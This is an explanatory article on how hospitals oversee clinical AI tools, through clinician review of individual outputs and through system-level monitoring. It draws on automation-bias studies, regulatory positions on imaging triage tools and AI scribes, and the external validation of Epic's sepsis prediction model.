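# Reviewing single outputs and monitoring the whole system: oversight of AI tools in clinical use

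## Two ways of overseeing an AI tool in use

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to look for disease on scans, warn staff that a patient is getting worse and write up consultations. All these tools make some mistakes, and a hospital can watch for them in two ways. The first is output review, in which a person checks one output for one patient, before or while acting on it. The second is system-level monitoring, in which someone tracks the tool's inputs, outputs, use and results across many cases over time.

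In output review, a clinician checks a single output at the bedside or the reporting screen, often within minutes. She can compare it with the image, the notes and sometimes the patient, then accept it, overrule it or order another test. Her decision affects only that patient and does not change how the tool processes the next case.

System-level monitoring runs more slowly, perhaps through a weekly look at a dashboard or an audit every few months. A lead radiologist, a medical physicist and someone from IT might do it, and they often reach a case after the patient has gone home. They can rarely help that patient, but they can help later ones by retraining staff, limiting the tool to certain patients, asking the supplier for a repair or switching the tool off while they investigate. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting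 of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), sorts what they should watch into people (do staff use the tool as intended?), process (does it handle every relevant image promptly?) and product (does it find what it should?). It also separates periodic audits, which score a batch of outputs against the right answers, from routine tracking of simpler signals, such as how often the tool raises a flag. Both are system-level monitoring because they look for patterns across cases.

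Clinicians review single outputs. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the tool to use, so it chooses where the tool runs, trains the staff and sets up its own monitoring. The manufacturer, the company legally responsible for placing the tool on the market, controls the software and hears from many hospitals. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain, sets the terms on which a product can be sold and can intervene afterwards. A platform supplier may also be involved, whose software passes images to several companies' tools, and the College advises hospitals to settle which supplier does what. A British national commission on AI regulation wants contracts to specify who is responsible for what, partly so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once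 a tool is running, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

### A tool that flags collapsed lungs

A hypothetical hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 500 show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The condition can become an emergency. An AI tool checks each X-ray for signs of it and moves any X-ray that shows them to the top of the radiologists' reading list. One of the hospital's 25 radiologists still reads every X-ray, so the tool changes only how long each patient waits.

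The tool's sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it classifies correctly, is 90%. Its specificity, the same share for patients without the condition, is 95%. The year then comes out like this:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 2,475 | 2,925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 47,025 | 47,075 |
| Total | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

The tool correctly flags 450 of the 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung (90%) and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 2,475 of the 49,500 X-rays without one (5%). Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 450 / (450 + 2,475), or about 15%. This share is low despite the tool's respectable accuracy in each group because X-rays without a collapsed lung outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

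Whether 15% is tolerable depends on the consequences of a flag. Here the whole hospital gets about eight flags a day, and a false one makes a radiologist look at an X-ray sooner than necessary. A miss is worse, because it leaves someone with a collapsed lung in the ordinary queue. If the 25 radiologists share the work evenly, each reads 2,000 X-rays a year and sees 117 flags, of which 18 are right and 99 wrong. Each also comes across two misses a year. A radiologist can learn very little about the tool from two cases, but the hospital as a whole has fifty to study.

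This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which 500 X-rays show a collapsed lung. To score the tool's outputs, the hospital needs a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the right answer. The Royal College of Radiologists would ideally use pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. For a collapsed lung the report is the easy choice, but radiologists miss cases too. Suppose their reports overlook 20 of the 500, all of them faint, and the tool misses 15 of the same 20. Scored against the reports, the tool has caught 445 of 480 cases, or 93%, although it has really caught 450 of 500, or 90%. The five overlooked cases it caught are counted as false alarms. The College's remedy is to have an expert radiologist settle each disagreement between tool and report. That would correct the scoring of those five,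 but the other 15 would stay hidden because the tool and the report agree on them.

The figures can also go out of date because of drift, a change over time in the tool's inputs or in their relation to the right answer, which may alter performance. Possible causes include a new X-ray machine that produces images with a different contrast, or a change in the patients. If the hospital opened a trauma unit and collapsed lungs doubled to 1,000, still among 50,000 X-rays, the tool at unchanged sensitivity and specificity would give 900 correct flags and 2,450 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would rise from 15% to 27% with no change to the software, so drift can improve a figure as well as worsen it.

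Finally, the figures hold only for the tool's intended purpose, which is the use, users and patients the manufacturer specifies. If the manufacturer specifies that this tool is for adults and for putting a radiologist's reading list in order, a child's X-ray falls outside the intended purpose, and the 90% and 95% may not apply to it. The same is true of an adult's X-ray when an emergency doctor sends the patient home because no flag appeared, since the doctor is using the tool to rule out a disease rather than to order a reading list.

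### When clinical software is a medical device

Intended purpose also largely determines whether a tool is legally a medical device, and so whether device regulation applies to it. Under British law, as set out in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), software is a device if its purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The regulator judges the purpose from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. Use in a hospital does not by itself make a product a device. If the sales material makes medical claims, adding a disclaimer does not exempt the product.

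The collapsed-lung tool is a device in both the United States and Europe. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats any software that analyses a medical image for a medical purpose as a device. Software that uses other information, such as diagnoses and routine test results in the patient's record, can escape regulation if it supports a health professional's decision and lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. In effect, output review can be a reason not to regulate under American law. The FDA does not extend this to urgent decisions because it considers a hurried clinician to have too little time to check and to be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is therefore a device even if it doesn't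 analyse images.

Radiology triage software, which includes the collapsed-lung tool, is a separate device type in the United States. A petition filed in October 2025 sought to exempt this and three related types from FDA review before sale under certain conditions. The FDA refused in April 2026, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of post-market monitoring among the agency's reasons. The FDA's news log, *CDRH New* (2026), records a Federal Register notice of 16 September 2026 about exemption for the same groups of devices.

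Many note-writing tools are not medical devices. These "AI scribes" listen to a consultation and draft a transcript, summary or letter. In July 2026 the MHRA stated that a product intended solely for this work, with a clinician reviewing the draft, is not a device. In the MHRA's examples, a scribe that summarises conversations is not a device, but an identical scribe becomes one if its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A scribe that orders follow-up tests without a clinician's confirmation is a device however it is advertised. The FDA explains that American law likewise excludes software for administrative support and for electronic patient records, though a product that also suggests diagnoses would need separate assessment.

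Doctors and patient advocates objected that the British decision leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess, as BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* points out that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as low-risk devices to join the NHS's list of suppliers. The objection has force because, if a scribe is not a device, its manufacturer has no duty under device law to follow its performance after sale. That leaves the clinician's reading of each draft, plus whatever monitoring the hospital or the supplier chooses to do.

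### Surveillance by the manufacturer and monitoring by the hospital

For devices, that duty on the manufacturer is called post-market surveillance, which means collecting and acting on safety and performance data once a device is on sale. It grew out of harm from physical products. In the United States, injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, helped bring about a 1976 law. According to the FDA's timeline, the law gave the agency risk classes for devices, requirements for reporting adverse events and the power to ban a product. Voluntary reporting had begun in 1973. According to the National Academies, reporting became compulsory for manufacturers in 1984 and for hospitals under a 1990 Act, and manufacturers came to supply about 93% of the reports. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) notes that the reports often held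 too little information to link the device with the patient's problem.

A hospital's post-deployment monitoring is system-level monitoring by the organisation that uses the tool, and it differs from post-market surveillance in reach. The manufacturer follows one product through all the hospitals that buy it, and might notice that false alarms rose wherever a certain X-ray machine was in use. The hospital follows the tool in one place, with its own machines, patients and habits of work. It can find out what became of the patients and whether its radiologists have begun to ignore the flags, which the manufacturer generally cannot. The Royal College of Radiologists observes that suppliers may lack data on patients' ethnicity or deprivation because of privacy rules. It nonetheless expects manufacturers to run the large comparisons between demographic groups, with hospitals contributing data,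 since one department would struggle to do this alone. (The terms are not always so tidy in practice. The College itself labels its model for a hospital audit of a collapsed-lung tool a "post-market surveillance audit".)

### How many tools, and how well tested

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and none of the devices used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). These figures show what hospitals can buy, but not how many hospitals use each tool or on how many patients. They also leave out software that is not a device, such as AI scribes.

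Few of these devices have been tested to see whether they improve patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review in PLOS Digital Health, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials and publications linked to all the devices they could identify up to 5 December 2025. Their total of 1,357 is lower than the FDA list's for the same year, perhaps because they merged two catalogues and removed duplicates. They found registered trials for 34 of the devices (2.5%). Only three devices (0.2%) had a study whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

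The 0.2% is probably too low. The reviewers took trial registrations from links in the FDA's summaries of each device, so they could have missed a trial that began after authorisation unless their separate literature search found it. They also acknowledge that manufacturers may hold unpublished studies. Their definition of a patient outcome is strict. A trial of the collapsed-lung tool would reasonably measure the minutes from X-ray to report, but Abulibdeh and colleagues would class that as a measure of process. Even a tenfold undercount would leave about 98% of the devices without a study of patient outcomes, though the reviewers had no comparison group of devices without AI, so this gap may be common to medical devices in general. A hospital that buys one of these devices will usually have evidence of how accurately it classified a set of past cases, but will have to find out for itself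 how the device affects its own patients.

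## How clinicians review single outputs, and how often they catch errors

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026), which notes that this safeguard also places much of the responsibility on doctors. How well the safeguard works varies widely. In one mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right in only a fifth of the cases where they saw a wrong AI suggestion. In a study of skin disease, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it nine times out of ten when the tool was wrong and its evidence looked weak to them.

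### From output to decision

A review begins when the output reaches the clinician. The hypothetical tool that flags collapsed lungs moves a flagged X-ray to the top of the radiologist's list, so the output reaches her before she opens the image. She looks for the edge of the lung, compares the X-ray with any earlier one, and reads why the patient came in. Then she either accepts the flag and rings the ward, or rejects it by reporting that the lung has not collapsed. An X-ray without a flag needs the same care, since the tool may have missed a collapsed lung, but nothing on the screen prompts her to suspect one.

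With a draft from an AI scribe, the clinician has a third choice, which is to edit it. She checks the draft against her memory of the consultation, corrects it and signs. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted notes, reports that clinicians in a simulation took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each note. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the same review, because the reader has to notice what is absent. A doctor will probably notice if a draft names the wrong drug, but is less likely to notice if it leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned in passing.

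The software may log the clinician's choice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes, and the supplier reported what percentage of the text they had edited. The physicians also rated 356 of the notes (4.7%) for omissions, invented content and other errors. Logging takes more work with the collapsed-lung tool, because the radiologist writes her own report and doesn't interact with the flag. The hospital has to give her a button for agreeing or disagreeing, or compare flags with reports afterwards. Either way, the log records her decision and perhaps how long she took, but not how carefully she checked.

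### Four conditions for an effective review

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who argue that a clinician's involvement amounts to oversight only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene.

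For the collapsed-lung tool, knowledge would include how often it misses a case, how often its flags are wrong and which patients the manufacturer designed it for. The radiologist does not need to know how the software computes its answer. The second condition is time, which Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, lists as "cognitive space". A radiologist who takes three phone calls during a reading has little cognitive space, even if the rota allows enough time.

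Authority and ability to intervene are easier to overlook. A junior doctor who thinks a sepsis alarm is false lacks authority if hospital rules oblige her to start treatment anyway. She lacks the ability to intervene if the software has already sent the order to the pharmacy by the time she reads the alarm. A hospital can fail to meet any of these conditions and still collect a signature for every output. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of nursing studies, also makes the point that a signature records a checkpoint but doesn't show that the signer could have stopped anything.

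The four conditions come from reasoning about what review requires, and nobody has measured how much each one contributes. The experiments below mostly concern knowledge and time. Participants had more freedom than many clinicians have at work, because they could reject any output without asking permission, but they still accepted many wrong outputs.

### What clinicians do when the tool is wrong

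*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an early mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among moderately experienced radiologists the share fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and among very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

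These effects are very large, but the set-up was artificial. The AI product did not exist, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an algorithm, but it is a poor guide to how often a real tool would mislead them.

Also in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and recommendations from systematically biased AI. The recommendations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). This result counts against the popular idea that clinicians who can see why a model reached its answer will notice when the reason is bad.

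Later imaging studies also found that less experienced readers are easier to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With three readers in each group, one unusually trusting person could account for much of the difference. But *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable, in a study where AI led some readers to miss cancers.

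Large language models (LLMs) generate text, which gives reviewers more to read and be persuaded by. In 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects against this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group.

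The loss per error was larger than these averages suggest. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole 14-point loss came from the other three cases, where it averaged 28 points. Physicians did not have to look at the recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without the training, so it cannot show whether the course reduced automation bias, only that a good deal remained afterward.

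In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a different safeguard, citations. They built a tool that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions (736 decisions in all), first alone and then after seeing the tool's answer and sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

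In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the tool gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. A careful reviewer should check the sources, yet here a source that seemed to support the tool's answer was associated with giving up the right one. The numbers are small and the physicians' judgements of the citations were not randomised, so harder questions might explain part of the gap.

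### Where review worked

Other results are much better than the mammography result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI tool. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the tool's error. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those diagnoses wrong with or without the tool.

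Human review also works well on notes made by speech recognition. *For the record* cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors tend to be easy to spot, such as a word that makes no sense in its sentence. A scribe built on an LLM writes fluent prose even when the content is wrong, so the result may not apply to LLM scribes. The equivalent figure for them seems to be unknown. *From authoring to editing* notes that studies of AI scribes in use have measured time and workload, but not whether clinicians catch the errors in their drafts.

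Evidence from everyday care is scarce, but one of the few trials is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. Copying the chatbot's assessments should have made the notes differ, but a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

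Specialists working in their own field seem to resist incorrect AI advice better. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI when classifying images. The two studies also used different tasks, so expertise is only one possible explanation.

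### How many errors get past the reviewer

The number of a tool's errors that reach patients depends on the tool and the reviewer together:

errors reaching patients = tool's error rate × (1 − share the reviewer catches)

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians catch 80% of its errors. Then 2% of all cases (10% × 0.2) end with an uncaught error. The manufacturer releases a better version that is wrong in only 5% of cases, but clinicians now rarely see it fail, so they become less vigilant and catch only 50% of its errors. Uncaught errors rise to 2.5% of cases (5% × 0.5), leaving patients slightly worse off. If clinicians had kept catching 80%, the rate would have fallen to 1%. The upgrade increases uncaught errors whenever clinicians catch less than 60% of the new version's errors.

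To work out how safe a tool is in use, a hospital needs to know both its accuracy and its catch rate, the share of its errors that clinicians catch. The catch rate is much harder to find, because the log doesn't show errors that nobody caught. It may also differ between types of error. Clinicians might catch nearly all the absurd errors but few of the plausible ones, so an improved version that makes only plausible errors could lower the catch rate even if clinicians tried as hard as before.

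The formula also leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting correct outputs. In the mammography experiment, suggestions were correct for 28 of the 40 mammograms after the warm-up and wrong for the other 12. At the reported rates, an inexperienced radiologist would misjudge about 6 of the 28 and about 10 of the 12, or 15 to 16 in total. If she had copied every suggestion without looking, she would have been wrong on 12. A very experienced radiologist would be wrong on 11 or 12, so even her review would be little or no better than copying.

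The same thing happened with the dermatology questions. Based on Chanda and colleagues' figures, their tool was right on about 88% of the 192 questions that three physicians assessed, while physicians using it were right in 82.6% of all their decisions. The physicians often stuck with a wrong answer when the tool had the right one. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI also did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

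Dropping the reviewer on this evidence would be rash. In a test built from images or written questions, the doctor and the tool have the same information, but at the bedside the doctor can examine the patient, ask another question or learn that the scan belongs to someone else. Most randomised studies of LLM support have used fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, so they leave out much of what a reviewer could add.

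### Why attention falls as errors become rare

Checking takes effort, and it turns up fewer errors as a tool improves. If editing a scribe's draft takes 4.5 minutes and one draft in 20 contains a serious error, a doctor spends 90 minutes for each serious error she finds. If one draft in 200 does, she spends 15 hours. She also has other patients waiting, so skimming the drafts is understandable. On most days nothing bad comes of it, which makes it easier to skim again the next day.

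This fits older research on pilots, soldiers and medical staff. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of how people use automated aids in a 2010 paper, and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. On this account, telling clinicians to be more careful will achieve little, because the extra attention has to come from some other task.

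Most of the collapsed-lung tool's flags are wrong, so a radiologist has good reason to check them. But only about one in 940 unflagged X-rays shows a collapsed lung, so she could easily come to treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear. How common a disease is on the reading list may also affect radiologists' judgment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that when a tool sorts likely cancers into one list, radiologists unconsciously change how readily they call something abnormal.

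None of the experiments above varied the tool's error rate to see whether the catch rate changed, so the drop from 80% to 50% in the example is an assumption. The lung pathology trial is some evidence against it, since errors were rare there and did little damage, but people in a trial know they are being scored and may check more carefully. In the mammography and ChatGPT studies, 30% and 50% of suggestions were wrong, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a good tool at work.

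A hospital can watch for signs that clinicians are reviewing AI outputs less thoroughly. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports a February 2026 discussion about a tool that summarises patients' records for clinicians, who can edit and rate the summaries. Participants doubted that this check would stay effective as users grew used to the tool. They suggested tracking whether clinicians spend less time on each review or send less feedback, and they attributed overreliance more to the software, the workplace and work pressure than to individual carelessness. A fall in edits is another possible sign. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers often measured editing by "edit distance", the amount of change between the draft and the final text. It also found that clinicians in pilots needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted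 replies to patients, so a hospital should find out why if clinicians begin sending most drafts unchanged.

The reason may be harmless, since drafts improve, people get faster with practice and some months bring simpler cases. The workshop's participants warned that these signals need careful interpretation. An independent check of a sample of drafts can help separate the explanations. Suppose clinicians edited 10% of last month's drafts and the check finds that 15% needed a correction. Then at least a third of the faulty drafts went out unedited. If only 2% needed a correction, the drop in edits looks like a good sign.

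### Reading before seeing the output

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. This should keep the output from influencing what they look for, though they can still change their minds afterwards.

In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of all assessments (38 of 560). The experts must have switched in more than 7% of the cases where the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where it was right. Under time pressure, the frequency of automation bias stayed at about 7%, but the pressure seemed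 to make the resulting errors bigger.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, also recorded participants' decisions before and after AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). The dermatologists also answered first without the tool, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted.

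These losses are smaller than those in the mammography experiment, where radiologists had the suggestion from the start, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the order of reading. Everett and colleagues' trial compared the two orders directly, using AI as a first or second opinion. Both orders improved diagnosis over conventional resources.

Reading first does create a useful record of what the clinician thought before and after seeing the tool's output, so the hospital can count how often the tool changed a right answer into a wrong one. It takes more time, since the clinician does all the work she would have done without the tool. It also makes little sense for some tools. A radiologist cannot ignore a flag that has already reordered her list, and nobody will write a full letter just to compare it with the scribe's.

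### Warnings about single outputs

If clinicians' attention is limited, it would help them to know which outputs need the closest checking. Explanations have not reliably shown them this. They failed in Jabbour's experiment, convincing citations misled the dermatologists, and Digital Health Insights reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which adding explanations to AI advice on skin lesions could do more harm than good. A warning is simpler because it marks a particular output as doubtful and leaves the clinician to review it again.

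*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which researchers at Stanford built to check a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five separate models that do the same job as the hospital's tool each examine the scan, and the system counts how many agree with the tool's answer. Strong agreement suggests that the radiologist can be more confident in the answer, and weak agreement triggers a warning. The system doesn't need access to the tool's internal workings, which manufacturers rarely give.

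The team tested the system on 2,919 past scans analyzed by an FDA-cleared tool, which was wrong on 592 of them. At least one of the five models gave a different answer from the tool in 454 of those cases (77%), but all five made the same error in the other 138. These were mostly very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding. They are the most worrying cases because the system would have signaled to the radiologist to be more confident in a wrong answer, on scans that are hard for people too.

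Disagreement by one model does not trigger a warning. When the tool reports a bleed, at least three of the five have to disagree, and when it reports no bleed, all five do. The team then estimated how much accuracy would improve, relative to the tool alone, if radiologists reviewed the doubtful cases, and how many of those reviews would be unnecessary. They did this for three levels of prevalence, the share of scans that show a bleed:

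| Prevalence | Tool reports a bleed: gain in accuracy | False alarms | Tool reports no bleed: gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The warnings are most useful when the tool reports a bleed and bleeds are rare. Many of the positive results are then wrong, as with the collapsed-lung tool, so there are many errors to catch. When the tool reports no bleed, it is usually right, and the warnings mostly interrupt clinicians needlessly. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, conclude that when bleeds are rare, false alarms on these negative results often outweigh the gains.

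That conclusion is debatable, because it treats a missed bleed and an unnecessary review as equally serious. At 5% prevalence, the figures amount to roughly 4 missed bleeds corrected and 14 unnecessary reviews for every 1,000 negative results, which many hospitals would accept. The bigger weakness is that no radiologist in the study worked with the warnings. The team assumed radiologists would correct every error they were warned about, so the catch rate for those cases is 100% by assumption. The system also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups.

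*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial that tested warnings on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. The design partly resembles that of the 2025 trial in Pakistan, but here both groups saw the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

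This is the best evidence so far that warnings, which should help in theory, also help actual users. Planted errors lowered performance by 14 points in the earlier trial, and this result suggests that warnings might recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different models and different physicians. Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the coloured lights together, the trial cannot separate their effects. It also had errors in half the cases, so there were many errors to flag. If a tool is wrong once in a hundred cases, most red lights could be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them as well.

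## Which failures each kind of oversight can detect

A clinician who checks every output carefully still learns about the tool only from her own cases. Suppose the collapsed-lung tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, perhaps because the hospital has bought new X-ray machines. The tool now misses 100 of the year's 500 collapsed lungs instead of 50. If 25 radiologists share the cases, a typical radiologist sees four misses a year, up from two.

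She cannot tell this from chance. Each radiologist reads about 20 X-rays a year that show a collapsed lung, and even when the tool works normally, about three of the 25 will see four or more misses. After the fall in sensitivity, about five of the 25 will see two or fewer and have no reason to think anything has changed. The hospital's total is much steadier. In a normal year, it would rarely fall outside the range of 37 to 63, so 100 misses means something has gone wrong.

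Even if radiologists reviewing each output find every collapsed lung that the tool missed, nobody learns that the tool has got worse unless someone adds up their corrections.

### Failures that a reviewer cannot see

Sometimes there is no output to review. If the connection between an X-ray machine and the tool breaks, X-rays reach the radiologist unflagged and look just like those the tool has cleared. The hospital can spot this within a day by comparing how many X-rays were taken with how many the tool processed. Even counting flags would help, since the tool normally raises about eight a day and a day with none would be very unusual. Partial failures are harder to explain. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* describes a test in which a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs rejected 34 images, and the evaluators could not establish why.

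A tool may also work worse for some patients than for others. Suppose 60 of the 500 patients with a collapsed lung are over 80, and the tool's sensitivity is 75% for them and 92% for everyone else. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%. A radiologist would see two or three of these older patients a year and, on average, less than one miss among them. The hospital would have 15 misses among the 60, which is enough to raise suspicion, but only if someone sorts the results by age.

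The same error may recur at every hospital that uses a tool, and each may blame its own staff or patients. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from a widely used sepsis model jumped at the start of the pandemic, although the hospitals had fewer patients because of cancelled operations. A single hospital could have seen its own alerts rise, but the rise across four health systems points to a shared cause.

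### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and a high score can trigger an alert. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on past records from the University of Michigan's health system. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and used diagnosis codes and clinical criteria to identify sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%).

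The score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these (about 12%) involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%). It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not promptly received antibiotics, the group an alert could most plausibly have helped.

Clinicians would have struggled to discover from the alerts that the sepsis model missed two thirds of cases. They could see that most alerts were false, but only 15% of the collapsed-lung tool's flags are right, and it misses just 10% of cases. The two tools can look much alike to someone who reviews only alerts. The sepsis model missed more than five cases a day across the hospital, and none of these produced an alert for a clinician to check.

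The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Wong and colleagues found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

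Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from another hospital could give very different results. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study.

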